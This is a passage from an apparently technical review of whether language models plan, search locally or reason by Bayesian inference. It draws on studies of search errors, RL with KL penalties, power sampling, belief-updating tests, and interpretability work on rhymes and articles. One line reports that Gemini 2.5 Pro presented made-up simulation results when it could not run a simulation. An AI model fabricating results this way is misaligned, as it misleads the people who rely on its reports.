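A language model's evaluation is also less reliable than WalkSAT's. WalkSAT counts false clauses exactly, so any solution it returns is correct. A language model's check of its own work can be wrong, as GPT-4's was on graph colouring, and may not affect what the model does next.

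Finally, a reasoning trace often builds an answer piece by piece, whereas WalkSAT alters a complete one. But Hoos and Stützle also count some step-by-step construction as local search, so this difference is smaller than it seems. Their example is a travelling salesperson who always drives to the nearest unvisited city. Each leg is sensible, but the whole route usually isn't very good.

### Collections of heuristics

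Some writers on AI think that a language model is a huge collection of shallow heuristics, meaning short learned procedures that work well enough in certain situations, such as trying to factorise when a quadratic equation appears. On one version of this view, each forward pass quickly detects features of the text, uses them to select a few procedures, and passes the result on through the next token. Training favours procedures whose outputs others can use as inputs. A long trace is then a chain of small, separately learned moves with no general planner behind them.

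This would explain why models often seem to try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of each failure. It also fits the limit on the number of dependent steps in a forward pass.

Simple heuristics can combine to form an algorithm. A child who knows the sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add numbers of any length, though each piece of knowledge covers only one column. Planning can work the same way. In the three-block problem, one heuristic could predict the position after each move, another could estimate how many moves would remain, and a third could pick the move with the lowest estimate. A system that ran them in that order and made the chosen move would be planning in the strict sense.

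Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, provide a small test. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it was unusually good at decoding a shift of 13, the most common one on the internet, which suggests that it had memorised a lot about that code. But it was also better at small shifts than at large ones. Memory of common examples doesn't explain that, but a procedure that moves one letter at a time and sometimes slips would, because more moves give it more chances to slip. Defenders of the heuristics view answer that a "next letter" heuristic which the model can chain only a few times would give the same results. The disagreement is then partly about words, since both sides describe a short learned step that becomes unreliable when the model repeats it many times.

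A model made up of heuristics can still count as planning if it chooses the next heuristic by comparing where several would lead, rather than just using whichever one usually follows similar text.

### Wandering through the possibilities

Lu and colleagues argue that reasoning models wander through possible solutions rather than exploring them systematically. They describe a problem much as planning researchers do, and they count a trace as systematic exploration if it is valid, effective and necessary. A trace is valid if every move follows the rules, effective if it reaches at least one goal, and necessary if removing any state would make a move illegal or leave fewer goals or dead ends covered.

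For Hoos and Stützle, "systematic" describes a guarantee about an algorithm, while Lu and colleagues apply the term to a single trace. A model that follows a memorised route straight to the goal passes Lu and colleagues' test without searching. A perfect search of a problem with no solution fails the test because it never reaches a goal. An orderly trace is therefore no evidence of planning, though a wandering one is decent evidence of poor search.

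They tested six models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3, on eight tasks with known solution procedures:

- counting how often an item appears in a sequence
- finding the largest value in a window that slides along a sequence
- counting the islands on a grid of land and water
- finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another
- grouping points by distance
- splitting a number into prime factors
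- listing every distinct order of some items, including repeated ones
- playing the 24 Game

The models had to write their steps in a fixed format, so that a program could compare each trace with a correct one. Lu and colleagues sorted the errors they found into eight types:

| Class | Error | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | Considers something outside the problem, such as the twelfth letter of a ten-letter word |
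| Invalid exploration | Procedure omission | Skips a part of the search that it needs, or stops early |
| Invalid exploration | Incorrect backtracking | Returns to the wrong earlier state |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | Tries again something that it has already tried |
| Unnecessary exploration | Infinite self-loop | Repeats the same few steps without end |
| Evaluation error | State staleness | Works from a state that its own moves have since changed |
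| Evaluation error | Execution error | Makes a mistake in arithmetic or in looking something up |
| Evaluation error | Unfaithful conclusion | Gives an answer that doesn't match its trace |

Some of these errors are better evidence for local search than others. We would expect skipped branches, bad backtracking and repeated states from a searcher that doesn't keep track of where it has been. Arithmetic slips are weaker evidence because they would spoil a planner's work just as easily.

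Lu and colleagues measured how performance changes with difficulty on only one task, listing all the distinct orders of a set of items. The letters A, A and B, for example, have three distinct orders, and the number grows very fast as the list gets longer. As it grew, the share of orders that a model found fell, sooner for the smaller models but eventually for o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet too.

Such a decline could come partly from running out of tokens. Seven different items have 5,040 orders, and listing them at ten tokens each would take about 50,000 tokens, but the three smallest models had a limit of 32,768. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The study shows convincingly that those models did not search reliably, but it can't show that reasoning models in general are unable to.

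### How small omissions add up

Lu and colleagues also use a simple formula to explain why a wandering model might do very well on easy problems but fail badly on harder ones. They consider a tree in which every decision has two branches and *m* of the tips are correct answers. A systematic search explores every branch and always succeeds, while a wandering model sometimes skips a branch and misses everything beyond it.

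Let *q* be the probability that the model keeps the branch leading to a given answer at any one decision. To reach that answer it must keep the right branch every time. If the tree has *d* levels, counting the starting point as a level, there are *d* − 1 decisions, and the chance of reaching the answer is *q*^(*d*−1). The chance of missing it is 1 − *q*^(*d*−1). If the *m* answers are independent of one another, the chance of missing all of them is that number multiplied by itself *m* times. The probability of finding at least one is therefore:

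*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*

With *q* = 0.95, the model keeps the branch it needs 19 times out of 20:

| Levels in the tree (*d*) | Chance of success with one answer | Chance of success with eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | Above 0.999 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

With eight answers, the model is almost perfect at 10 levels and still very good at 20, but at 60 it fails two times out of three. It forgets branches at the same rate throughout. The extra answers compensate for this while the tree is shallow, so a test that stopped at 20 levels would not reveal the problem.

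The same formula shows why success on a hard problem doesn't prove that a model searches systematically. If *q* rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance of success at 60 levels with eight answers rises from 0.33 to 0.998. The model still wanders, and its success rate falls back to about a third at around 300 levels. A developer could therefore make the collapse happen only on much deeper problems just by making each step a little more reliable.

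The formula treats the answers as independent, so it often overestimates the chance of success. Answers in the same tree often share their early branches, and a model that drops a shared branch loses every answer on it. Suppose the eight answers separate only at the last three decisions in a tree of 30 levels. The model must first keep the right branch 26 times in a row, which has a probability of 0.26. Its chance of success is therefore at most 0.26, whereas the formula gives 0.87.

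The formula also describes a different process from local search with restarts. In the tree, a forgotten branch can't be recovered even with extra time, whereas a search that restarts gets another chance with every attempt. If a model picks the right branch 95% of the time and follows a single path through 60 levels to one answer, it succeeds on about 5% of attempts. With 100 independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise the answer, its chance of finding it at least once is above 99%. If it chose branches by coin toss, it would succeed about once in 576 million billion attempts, so restarts help much only if the model's moves are already good.

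## What counts as rational inference, and what each account predicts

Planning and local search are methods for finding an answer, while rational inference is a standard for judging beliefs and choices. A system could meet that standard by planning, by local search, or by some other method.

### Beliefs and choices

A rational agent gives each hypothesis a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

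Suppose a car won't start on a cold morning. The cause is either a flat battery, with probability 0.3, or thickened engine oil, with probability 0.7. The driver notices that the headlights are dim, which happens 80% of the time with a flat battery and 10% of the time with thick oil. Multiplying each cause's probability by how often it comes with dim headlights gives 0.24 for the battery and 0.07 for the oil. Dividing each by their sum gives updated probabilities of 0.77 and 0.23.

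The standard for choices is to take the option with the best expected result. Borrowing jump leads gets the driver to work in 10 minutes if the battery is flat. Otherwise it takes 60, because the driver must then catch the bus. Going straight to the bus takes 40. Before the driver looks at the headlights, borrowing the jump leads takes an expected 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 60 = 45 minutes, so the bus is better. Afterwards, the expected time falls to about 21 minutes, so the driver should borrow them.

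A language model can fit the rational inference account without doing this arithmetic, as long as its conclusions and choices come close to the results.

### Planning as inference

Researchers can also treat planning as inference, by assuming that the agent succeeded and asking which actions it probably took. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives each step a yes-or-no variable for whether the step is optimal. The probability of "yes" is exp(*r*), where *r* is the step's reward and is never positive. If the environment is deterministic and all actions are equally likely beforehand, assuming "yes" at every step makes the probability of a sequence of actions proportional to exp(total reward).

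In the three-block problem, the shortest plan takes three moves if it begins by moving C to the table, four if it begins by moving C onto B, and five if it begins by moving B onto C. If these three plans are the only candidates and each move has a reward of −1, their weights are exp(−3), exp(−4) and exp(−5), which give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The most probable first move, C to the table, is also the one the planner chose.

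This calculation includes value backup. Levine starts at the last step and works backwards, finding, for each state, the probability that every step from there on is optimal. The logarithm of that probability acts as the state's value. An action's value is its reward plus the value of the next state, and a soft version of the maximum combines the values of the available actions into the value of the current state.

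When outcomes involve chance, an agent that assumes it will succeed also assumes it will be lucky, which makes it too optimistic. Suppose it can choose between a certain result worth −1 and a gamble that yields 0 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth −5 on average, but under this inference its value is log(½ exp(0) + ½ exp(−10)), or about −0.69, so the agent prefers it. Levine describes a modification that removes this bias. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) prove that planning under uncertainty is a distinct type of inference, and that the types usually substituted for it are adequate only when outcomes have little randomness.

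### What reward training aims at

A similar argument describes an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability that the base model gives answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) the reward for that answer. Training on reward alone would push all the probability onto the highest-scoring answers. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, and look for the distribution *p* that maximises

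*J*(*p*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*))

Both sums run over all answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when *p* and *p*₀ are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, the best possible distribution is

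*p*\*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To derive this, write *r*(*y*) as β log exp(*r*(*y*)/β) and merge the two sums:

*J*(*p*) = −β Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*) / (*p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β))]

By the definition of *p*\*, the denominator equals *Z* *p*\*(*y*). Taking *Z* out of the logarithm gives

*J*(*p*) = β log *Z* − β Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*p*\*(*y*))

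The first term doesn't depend on *p*. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between *p* and *p*\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. *J* is therefore highest at *p* = *p*\*.

Suppose the base model gives a correct answer with probability 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.8. The rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.2 × exp(2) = 1.48 and 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8, so the correct answer's new probability is 1.48/2.28, or 0.65. *J* is then 0.41. Leaving the base model unchanged would score 0.20, and always giving the correct answer would score slightly less, because the penalty would cancel most of the reward.

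The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(*r*/β) in place of the likelihood of the evidence. But this doesn't mean that a model trained this way reasons rationally. The derivation works for any reward. If a faulty checker rewarded the wrong answer, the same formula would raise that answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.97. A table with two entries could match the formula perfectly without reasoning at all. The formula also gives probabilities for texts, assuming the text is good, whereas a rational reasoner needs probabilities for hypotheses about the world.

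*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses a simple choice problem to show how much this matters. In a version with 100 actions, one action gives a reward of 1 and 98 give slightly less. The last gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. A rational agent with many turns ahead would try the uncertain action once, since it would lose at most 3 and could gain an extra 1 on every later turn. An agent that weights each action by exp(expected reward) gives the uncertain action a weight of exp(0) and each of the others about exp(1). It would try the uncertain action about once in 270 turns, because the weights leave out the value of learning which reward the action gives.

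Real training may not reach the optimum either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Even at the optimum, a rewarded trace could come from planning, weighing evidence or a series of habits that happened to work.

### Sampling by local revision

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, leave the base model's weights unchanged and change only how text is sampled from it. They aim to sample from the power distribution, in which each complete text has a probability proportional to *p*₀(*y*)^α, with α above 1. This is a special case of the reward-training formula, in which the reward is log *p*₀(*y*) and 1/β is α − 1. The sampler therefore favours texts to which the base model already gives high probability, more strongly than ordinary sampling does, and uses no information about which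 answers are correct.

Sharpening each token's probabilities separately has a different effect. Suppose token *a* leads to one continuation with a total probability of 0.4, while token *b* leads to three with 0.2 each. With α = 2, the power distribution favours *a*, because 0.4² is 0.16 and three times 0.2² is 0.12. Token-by-token sharpening favours *b*, because it adds the three probabilities before squaring and so compares 0.4² with 0.6². In the power distribution, a token's weight depends on the probability of each continuation that follows it, which Karan and Du call an "implicit bias towards planning for future high likelihood tokens".

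No program could score every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeated revision. Their program has the model write a block of 192 tokens. It then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block. If the base model writes the revisions with its ordinary probabilities, the chance of keeping a new version is

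min(1, (*p*₀(new)/*p*₀(old))^(α−1))

With α = 4, the program always keeps a revision that is more probable than the old text. If the revision is half as probable, the program keeps it one time in eight. Karan and Du got their best results on reasoning tasks with more sharply peaked proposals, which require a correction to this rule.

This is stochastic local search, with the current text as the candidate and its probability as the score. Like WalkSAT, the program sometimes accepts a worse candidate. It is also approximate inference, because with enough revisions the texts it produces follow the power distribution. The sampler as a whole comes close to planning, since an early token is usually kept only if the text it leads to scores well. But the score measures a text's probability, and a probable text may not reach the goal.

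The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition mathematics problems from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Token-by-token sharpening reached 69.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on weighing whole continuations. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found much less benefit on harder competition problems with another base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on 90 problems from 2022 to 2024 was 10.0% with or without the revisions, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% across all the competition problems. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing positions at random wastes most of the effort, because the important choices occur at a few points where the model is uncertain.

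*Power-SMC* (2026) aims for the same distribution by extending a batch of texts in parallel, one token at a time, rather than revising finished text. It reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. Since two different procedures can solve the same inference problem, we can't tell which one produced a model's outputs just because the outputs match a rational standard well.

### Tests of belief updating

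At a minimum, a rational agent's probabilities shouldn't contradict one another. Someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns 1. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for guaranteed losses of this kind, known as Dutch books, in 30 sets of forecasting questions. When they asked a model related questions in separate conversations, its answers were inconsistent more than half the time in almost every test. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B in one case out of 30. The models could keep numbers consistent when those numbers were in view, but they didn't seem to draw on one stable set of beliefs across conversations.

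A rational agent's beliefs must also change by the right amount. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* on base models with up to about 14 billion parameters. In one example, they measured the probabilities a model assigned to Shakespeare and Jane Austen as a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker expressed a liking for social observers. They also measured the probability the model assigned to that remark given each favourite author, which determines the update Bayes' rule requires. Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between required and actual updates ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5.

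Every model updated too little. Even with that Qwen model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 typically multiplied them by about 3. Imran and colleagues suspect this is partly because the phrases they used as evidence were much less likely than the authors' names.

Larger models can overreact to evidence. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time. For an agent that starts with no idea of the bias, the rational probability that the next flip is heads, after *h* heads in *n* flips, is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 15 heads in 20 flips, it is 0.73. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to one half, while larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. In another task, larger models were better at working out what type of film viewer had produced a set of ratings, but not reliably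 better at predicting that viewer's rating of another film.

The order of evidence also affects the models' conclusions, though under Bayes' rule it shouldn't. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even with instructions in the prompt to update by Bayes' rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that updates were roughly Bayesian early in a game and became less so as it went on.

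Written reasoning makes a large difference. Filbry and colleagues built an artificial science task with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, using invented names and random probabilities so that a model couldn't rely on remembered facts. The model received all the probabilities, chose experiments one by one, and stated its beliefs after each result. A program calculated what an ideal Bayesian agent would have believed. Without reasoning traces, every model's final probability for the correct class was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal agent's. With traces, Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent, and the remaining errors in the models' traces were arithmetic mistakes.

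In a harder version, the calculation had no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues gave it a programming tool, it wrote and ran a simulation and again matched the ideal agent.

This is strong evidence that some reasoning models can do Bayesian inference when the task supplies the hypotheses and probabilities and asks for the result. It is weaker evidence of how they reach conclusions when nobody sets the problem out for them.

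### False first steps

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to explain why language models seem to plan only a short way ahead. On this account, a model infers a whole continuation from its prompt. The probability of each continuation depends on how well it explains the prompt and on how common such continuations are in general. A prompt written by a person differs from the text the model produces, so it leaves many continuations open and the model favors the common ones. As the model's own text builds up, the context becomes more familiar and the content of the prompt has more influence. The plan then shifts, which is why activations recorded early on predict later text poorly.

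In Yan and colleagues' first experiment, two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. The researchers then tried to predict later guesses from the models' activations. Predictions got much worse the further ahead they reached, but predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the sequence went on. By the end, they explained nearly 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's. This fits the account but doesn't prove that the models had a plan. They always took the most probable token, and a sequence that settles into a repeating pattern would also become easier to predict.

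In the second experiment, the models were given 64 random numbers from a normal distribution and had to continue the series. When the true mean was 10, the first number that Llama-3.1-8B added was −1.9 on average. When it instead received 64 numbers it had generated itself, the average was 9.4. But at true means of 30 and −30, Llama's first number was further off after its own numbers than after the real ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the differences were not statistically significant at any of the seven means tested.

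*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. A rational agent learns nothing about the world from its own guesses, so its probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction. The model's probabilities did drift over roughly the first five answers, then settled. Stable probabilities are necessary for rational belief, but a model that only copied the mix of its earlier answers could also produce them.

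### Learned explanatory forms

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models only appear to infer. People write down a lot of their reasoning, and a model trained on that writing learns what an explanation looks like. Asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, it may suggest the battery and the engine oil, then conclude that "based on your description" the battery is more likely, even though the question gave no details beyond the cold. On this view, the model picks one cause as more likely because explanations usually end that way.

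Floridi and colleagues made up the car answer, so it illustrates their view but doesn't test it. They acknowledge that models sometimes beat people at reasoning tasks, but reply that the models have seen many similar examples and can fail when a task is changed slightly.

Filbry and colleagues' results support both sides. Gemini invented simulation results that looked like an inference but had no calculation behind them, as Floridi and colleagues would expect. But familiar phrasing can't supply the right probabilities for eight imaginary proteins. A model that gets those right must be carrying out some procedure, even if it learned the procedure from text. One way to tell whether a model is carrying out a procedure or repeating familiar phrasing is to keep the form of a question fixed, change the strength of the evidence, and check whether the conclusion changes by the right amount.

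### What each account predicts

| What to test | Planning | Rational inference | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | The model represents states several steps ahead before it chooses | It does so when later consequences affect the choice, but not for questions of belief alone | It represents little beyond the next move |
| Value backup | A change in the value of a distant state changes the present choice | The choice changes as far as expected value requires | The choice stays the same until the search reaches that state |
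| Coverage | The model compares the main alternatives and drops those it judges worse | It gives each option attention in line with its probability and what is at stake | It repeats some options and never reaches others |
| Obfuscation | Performance drops little if the model can still follow the rules | Performance drops little unless the names carried evidence | Performance drops a lot, because familiar cues for good moves are gone |
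| Recovery from error | The model returns to the choice that caused the problem | It lowers its confidence by as much as the new evidence warrants | It alters its latest attempt or starts again, and may repeat the error |
| Irreversible early choices | The model avoids traps that lie within its lookahead | It avoids a trap when the expected loss exceeds the gain, and may gather information first | It falls into traps that look good at first, unless training has covered similar ones |

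Planning and rational inference lead to the same choices when the rules are known and nothing happens by chance, because the option with the best expected result is then the first step of the best plan. They differ under uncertainty. A planner may rely on badly wrong probabilities, and a system that diagnoses a fault well may never consider what to do about it. Local search makes the same choices as both when its moves are good enough.

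Value backup separates the accounts best because an experimenter can change the value of a distant state without changing anything near the present choice. Obfuscation is harder to interpret because a drop in performance counts against planning only if the model still predicts the effects of individual actions correctly.

The accounts are also compatible, because they can describe different parts of the same process. A reasoning model might generate two moves from learned patterns, write out where each leads, and choose between them based on how likely each is to work. Local search would describe where the moves came from, planning would describe the comparison, and rational inference would describe how well the choice fitted the evidence. The model might make its next decision in the same trace without comparing options.

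## Looking ahead without writing anything down

English speakers can't choose between "a" and "an" unless they know how the next word begins. A language model that writes one token at a time has the same problem. If it hasn't written down a plan, it has to choose the next word inside the network before it writes the article, which would be a very small case of latent planning. Researchers have looked for latent planning in articles and rhymes, where a later word constrains the text before it. They have also used route-finding puzzles to measure how many steps ahead a network can search in a single forward pass.

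### Why decoding a future word is not enough

The easiest way to look for a hidden plan is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a later word from the activations at an earlier position. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that several research groups were mistaken to take a successful probe as evidence of planning. A probe could easily predict the output of a model that always writes the same token, or of one that counts by twos, though neither model needs a plan. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

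*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses a rhyming couplet to explain how this could happen. Suppose the first line ends in "fright". When the network processes the line break, attention may carry over information about that word. A probe at the line break could then predict that the second line will end in a word like "night", even if nothing later in the network uses that information.

In ordinary text, their probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than word frequencies alone would. In couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better. So the networks encode more about a coming rhyme than about coming words in general, but they may not use that information.

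Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. First, the network must have a representation of a word beyond the next token that causes it to write that word later. They call this forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the network to write text before the word that suits it. They call this backward planning.

Their example of one without the other is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A network is planning forward if it represents "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and erasing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the network would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation did not shape the text leading up to "Austin".

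These conditions are weaker than the strict definition of planning, in which an evaluation of future states causes the choice. A poet who settles on "night" at once and then writes towards it meets both conditions, even if the poet never considered "light". Evidence of this kind can show that a represented future affects what a model writes now, but not that the model compared several futures.

### Rhymes and articles

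The first causal evidence came from Anthropic in 2025. Jack Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a separate network to split Haiku's activations into features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

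When they suppressed those features, Haiku ended the line with other rhymes much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added features for "green", they could make it end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The words before the ending also changed to fit it, from "like a starving", which leads up to an animal, to "a powerful", which leads up to a habit. The experiment therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, with a gap of several words between the plan and the planned word. In *What's the Plan? Metrics for Implicit Planning in LLMs*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

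Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. But the two smallest always chose "a", even when "an" was correct, and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

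Smaller models fail even when they can work out the later word. In a similar test, the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before stating the result of a subtraction. Models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog", because the upcoming number had too little influence on the verb.

To see whether the later word influenced the article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features representing words like "accountant" that were active at "is", the word before the article. Switching these features off in cases where a model had succeeded made it worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five in cases where it had failed made it much better, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect on "a". That makes sense if "a" is the default and the network needs information about the coming noun only to choose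 "an".

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether amplifying "accountant" raises the score of "an" directly, just because the two words' vectors happen to point in similar directions. When they amplified the noun's features while freezing all the others, the effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is a less plausible explanation for "is 1 dog left", where the model also got the earlier word right.

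Rhyming couplets are a harder test because the planned word is further away. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each model write a second line. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", for example, it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". When they traced how it rhymed, they found little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Partway through the line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of verse became active and made the model attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the sound it had to match. This is similar to a person improvising a line and thinking about the rhyme only near the end.

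Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and amplified those for another. The larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is high given that they originally rhymed only 60% of the time. This is good evidence of forward planning.

They found much less evidence that the models prepared for the new rhyme. They took two versions of the second line, one that a model had written under the intervention and one that it had written originally, and cut the last word from each. Then they had the model supply the missing word while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme, the line written under the intervention should have made it easier to reach, but the model reached it about equally often from either line. The intervention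 had changed the words in the middle of the line, but those changes didn't clearly help.

There were some exceptions over short distances. In a minority of couplets, the largest model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that became active just before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in passages from children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often. The models seem able to prepare for a word when it is only a short phrase away.

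### Why two studies of rhyme seem to disagree

Ma and Rui tested more models, with up to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, they saved a model's activations at one position in a first line and substituted them at the same position in a first line with a different rhyme.

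A substitution at the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where it changed the rhyme in 63% of samples at layer 33. That figure comes from just five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and its margin of error runs from 48% to 78%. The rhyme depended on the activations at the last word of the first line up to about layer 30, and on those at the line break after that. Ma and Rui traced most of the change to five attention heads, the units that move information between positions. In every other model, a substitution at the line break had almost no effect, but one at the last word changed the rhyme. Those models include the larger Llama-3.1-70B, so size alone doesn't produce the mechanism.

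Maar and colleagues, by contrast, report implicit planning in all 23 of the models they tested, which ranged from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many first lines that end in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. They then multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token in a new first line. After this change, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

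They also tested whether the earlier words of the second line led towards its last word. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, so nothing in the prompt indicated that the missing word should rhyme. They then had the model supply that word. All the models still chose a word with the right sound more often than chance. In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues pushed it towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

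The studies apply different criteria:

| Study | Position of the intervention | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | The new rhyme appears, and the new line makes it easier to reach than the original line does | New rhyme about 40% of the time in larger models, with no clear advantage for the new line |
| Ma and Rui | Line break, compared with the last word | The new rhyme appears after a change at the line break | A substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B |
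| Maar and colleagues | Usually the last word of the first line | The new rhyme appears, and the second line leads towards it with the first line removed | Evidence of planning in all 23 models |

The position of the intervention matters because the last word of the first line sets the rhyme. Changing that word's activations from those of "sick" to something more like those of "pain" may have much the same effect as changing the word itself. A model that looks back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme would then produce a different one, without having chosen anything in advance. The line break contains no rhyming word, so if intervening there changes the rhyme, the network has carried the rhyme forward to that point and uses it later.

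The studies agree well on this narrower point. Maar and colleagues also intervened at the line break and found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Even in those two models, the effect doesn't prove that the network has picked a particular word, because it may only have copied the sound to a more convenient place.

The two studies also test preparation differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the rest of the line. Maar and colleagues removed every other source of the rhyme, so even a little preparation would show up. But their measure could also show preparation where there was none, since a first line about a bird's wing might lead to a second line about birds, making "sing" a natural ending even if the model didn't plan a rhyme. The results with changed rhymes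 mostly rule this out, because the second lines led towards the new sound even though the first lines were the same.

Models can also prepare for a rhyme late in the line. "Bathed in a golden" leads up to "light", but a model could choose "light" after it has already written "Soaring above". In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for between 59% and 93% of the effect in four couplets and mattered mainly towards the end of the line. These findings are consistent with most open models of this size preparing for a rhyme only a few words ahead. Haiku may do more, since its features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break and seem to have shaped the construction of the whole line.

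The same difference in criteria explains the results with articles. Maar and colleagues found that pushing a model from one answer towards another, say from "an eye" to "a heart", shifted its use of "a" and "an" in the right direction in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models produced the correct article, and found that only their largest model reliably did. The upcoming noun can influence a model's choice of article even when that influence is too weak to determine the choice.

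Neither study found a general planning mechanism. Maar and colleagues found that answering questions and writing rhymes relied on different attention heads. Hanna and Ameisen describe planning abilities that models acquire piecemeal, starting with the common and easy ones. This is close to the view of a language model as a collection of separately learned heuristics, except that some of the heuristics look a few words ahead.

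Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to teach a model to plan more. If the network wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs does have to continue from its earlier choices, so this training may encourage more planning. They did not test this. Maar and colleagues did find stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, which suggests that training after pretraining can increase planning.

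### How far a single pass can search

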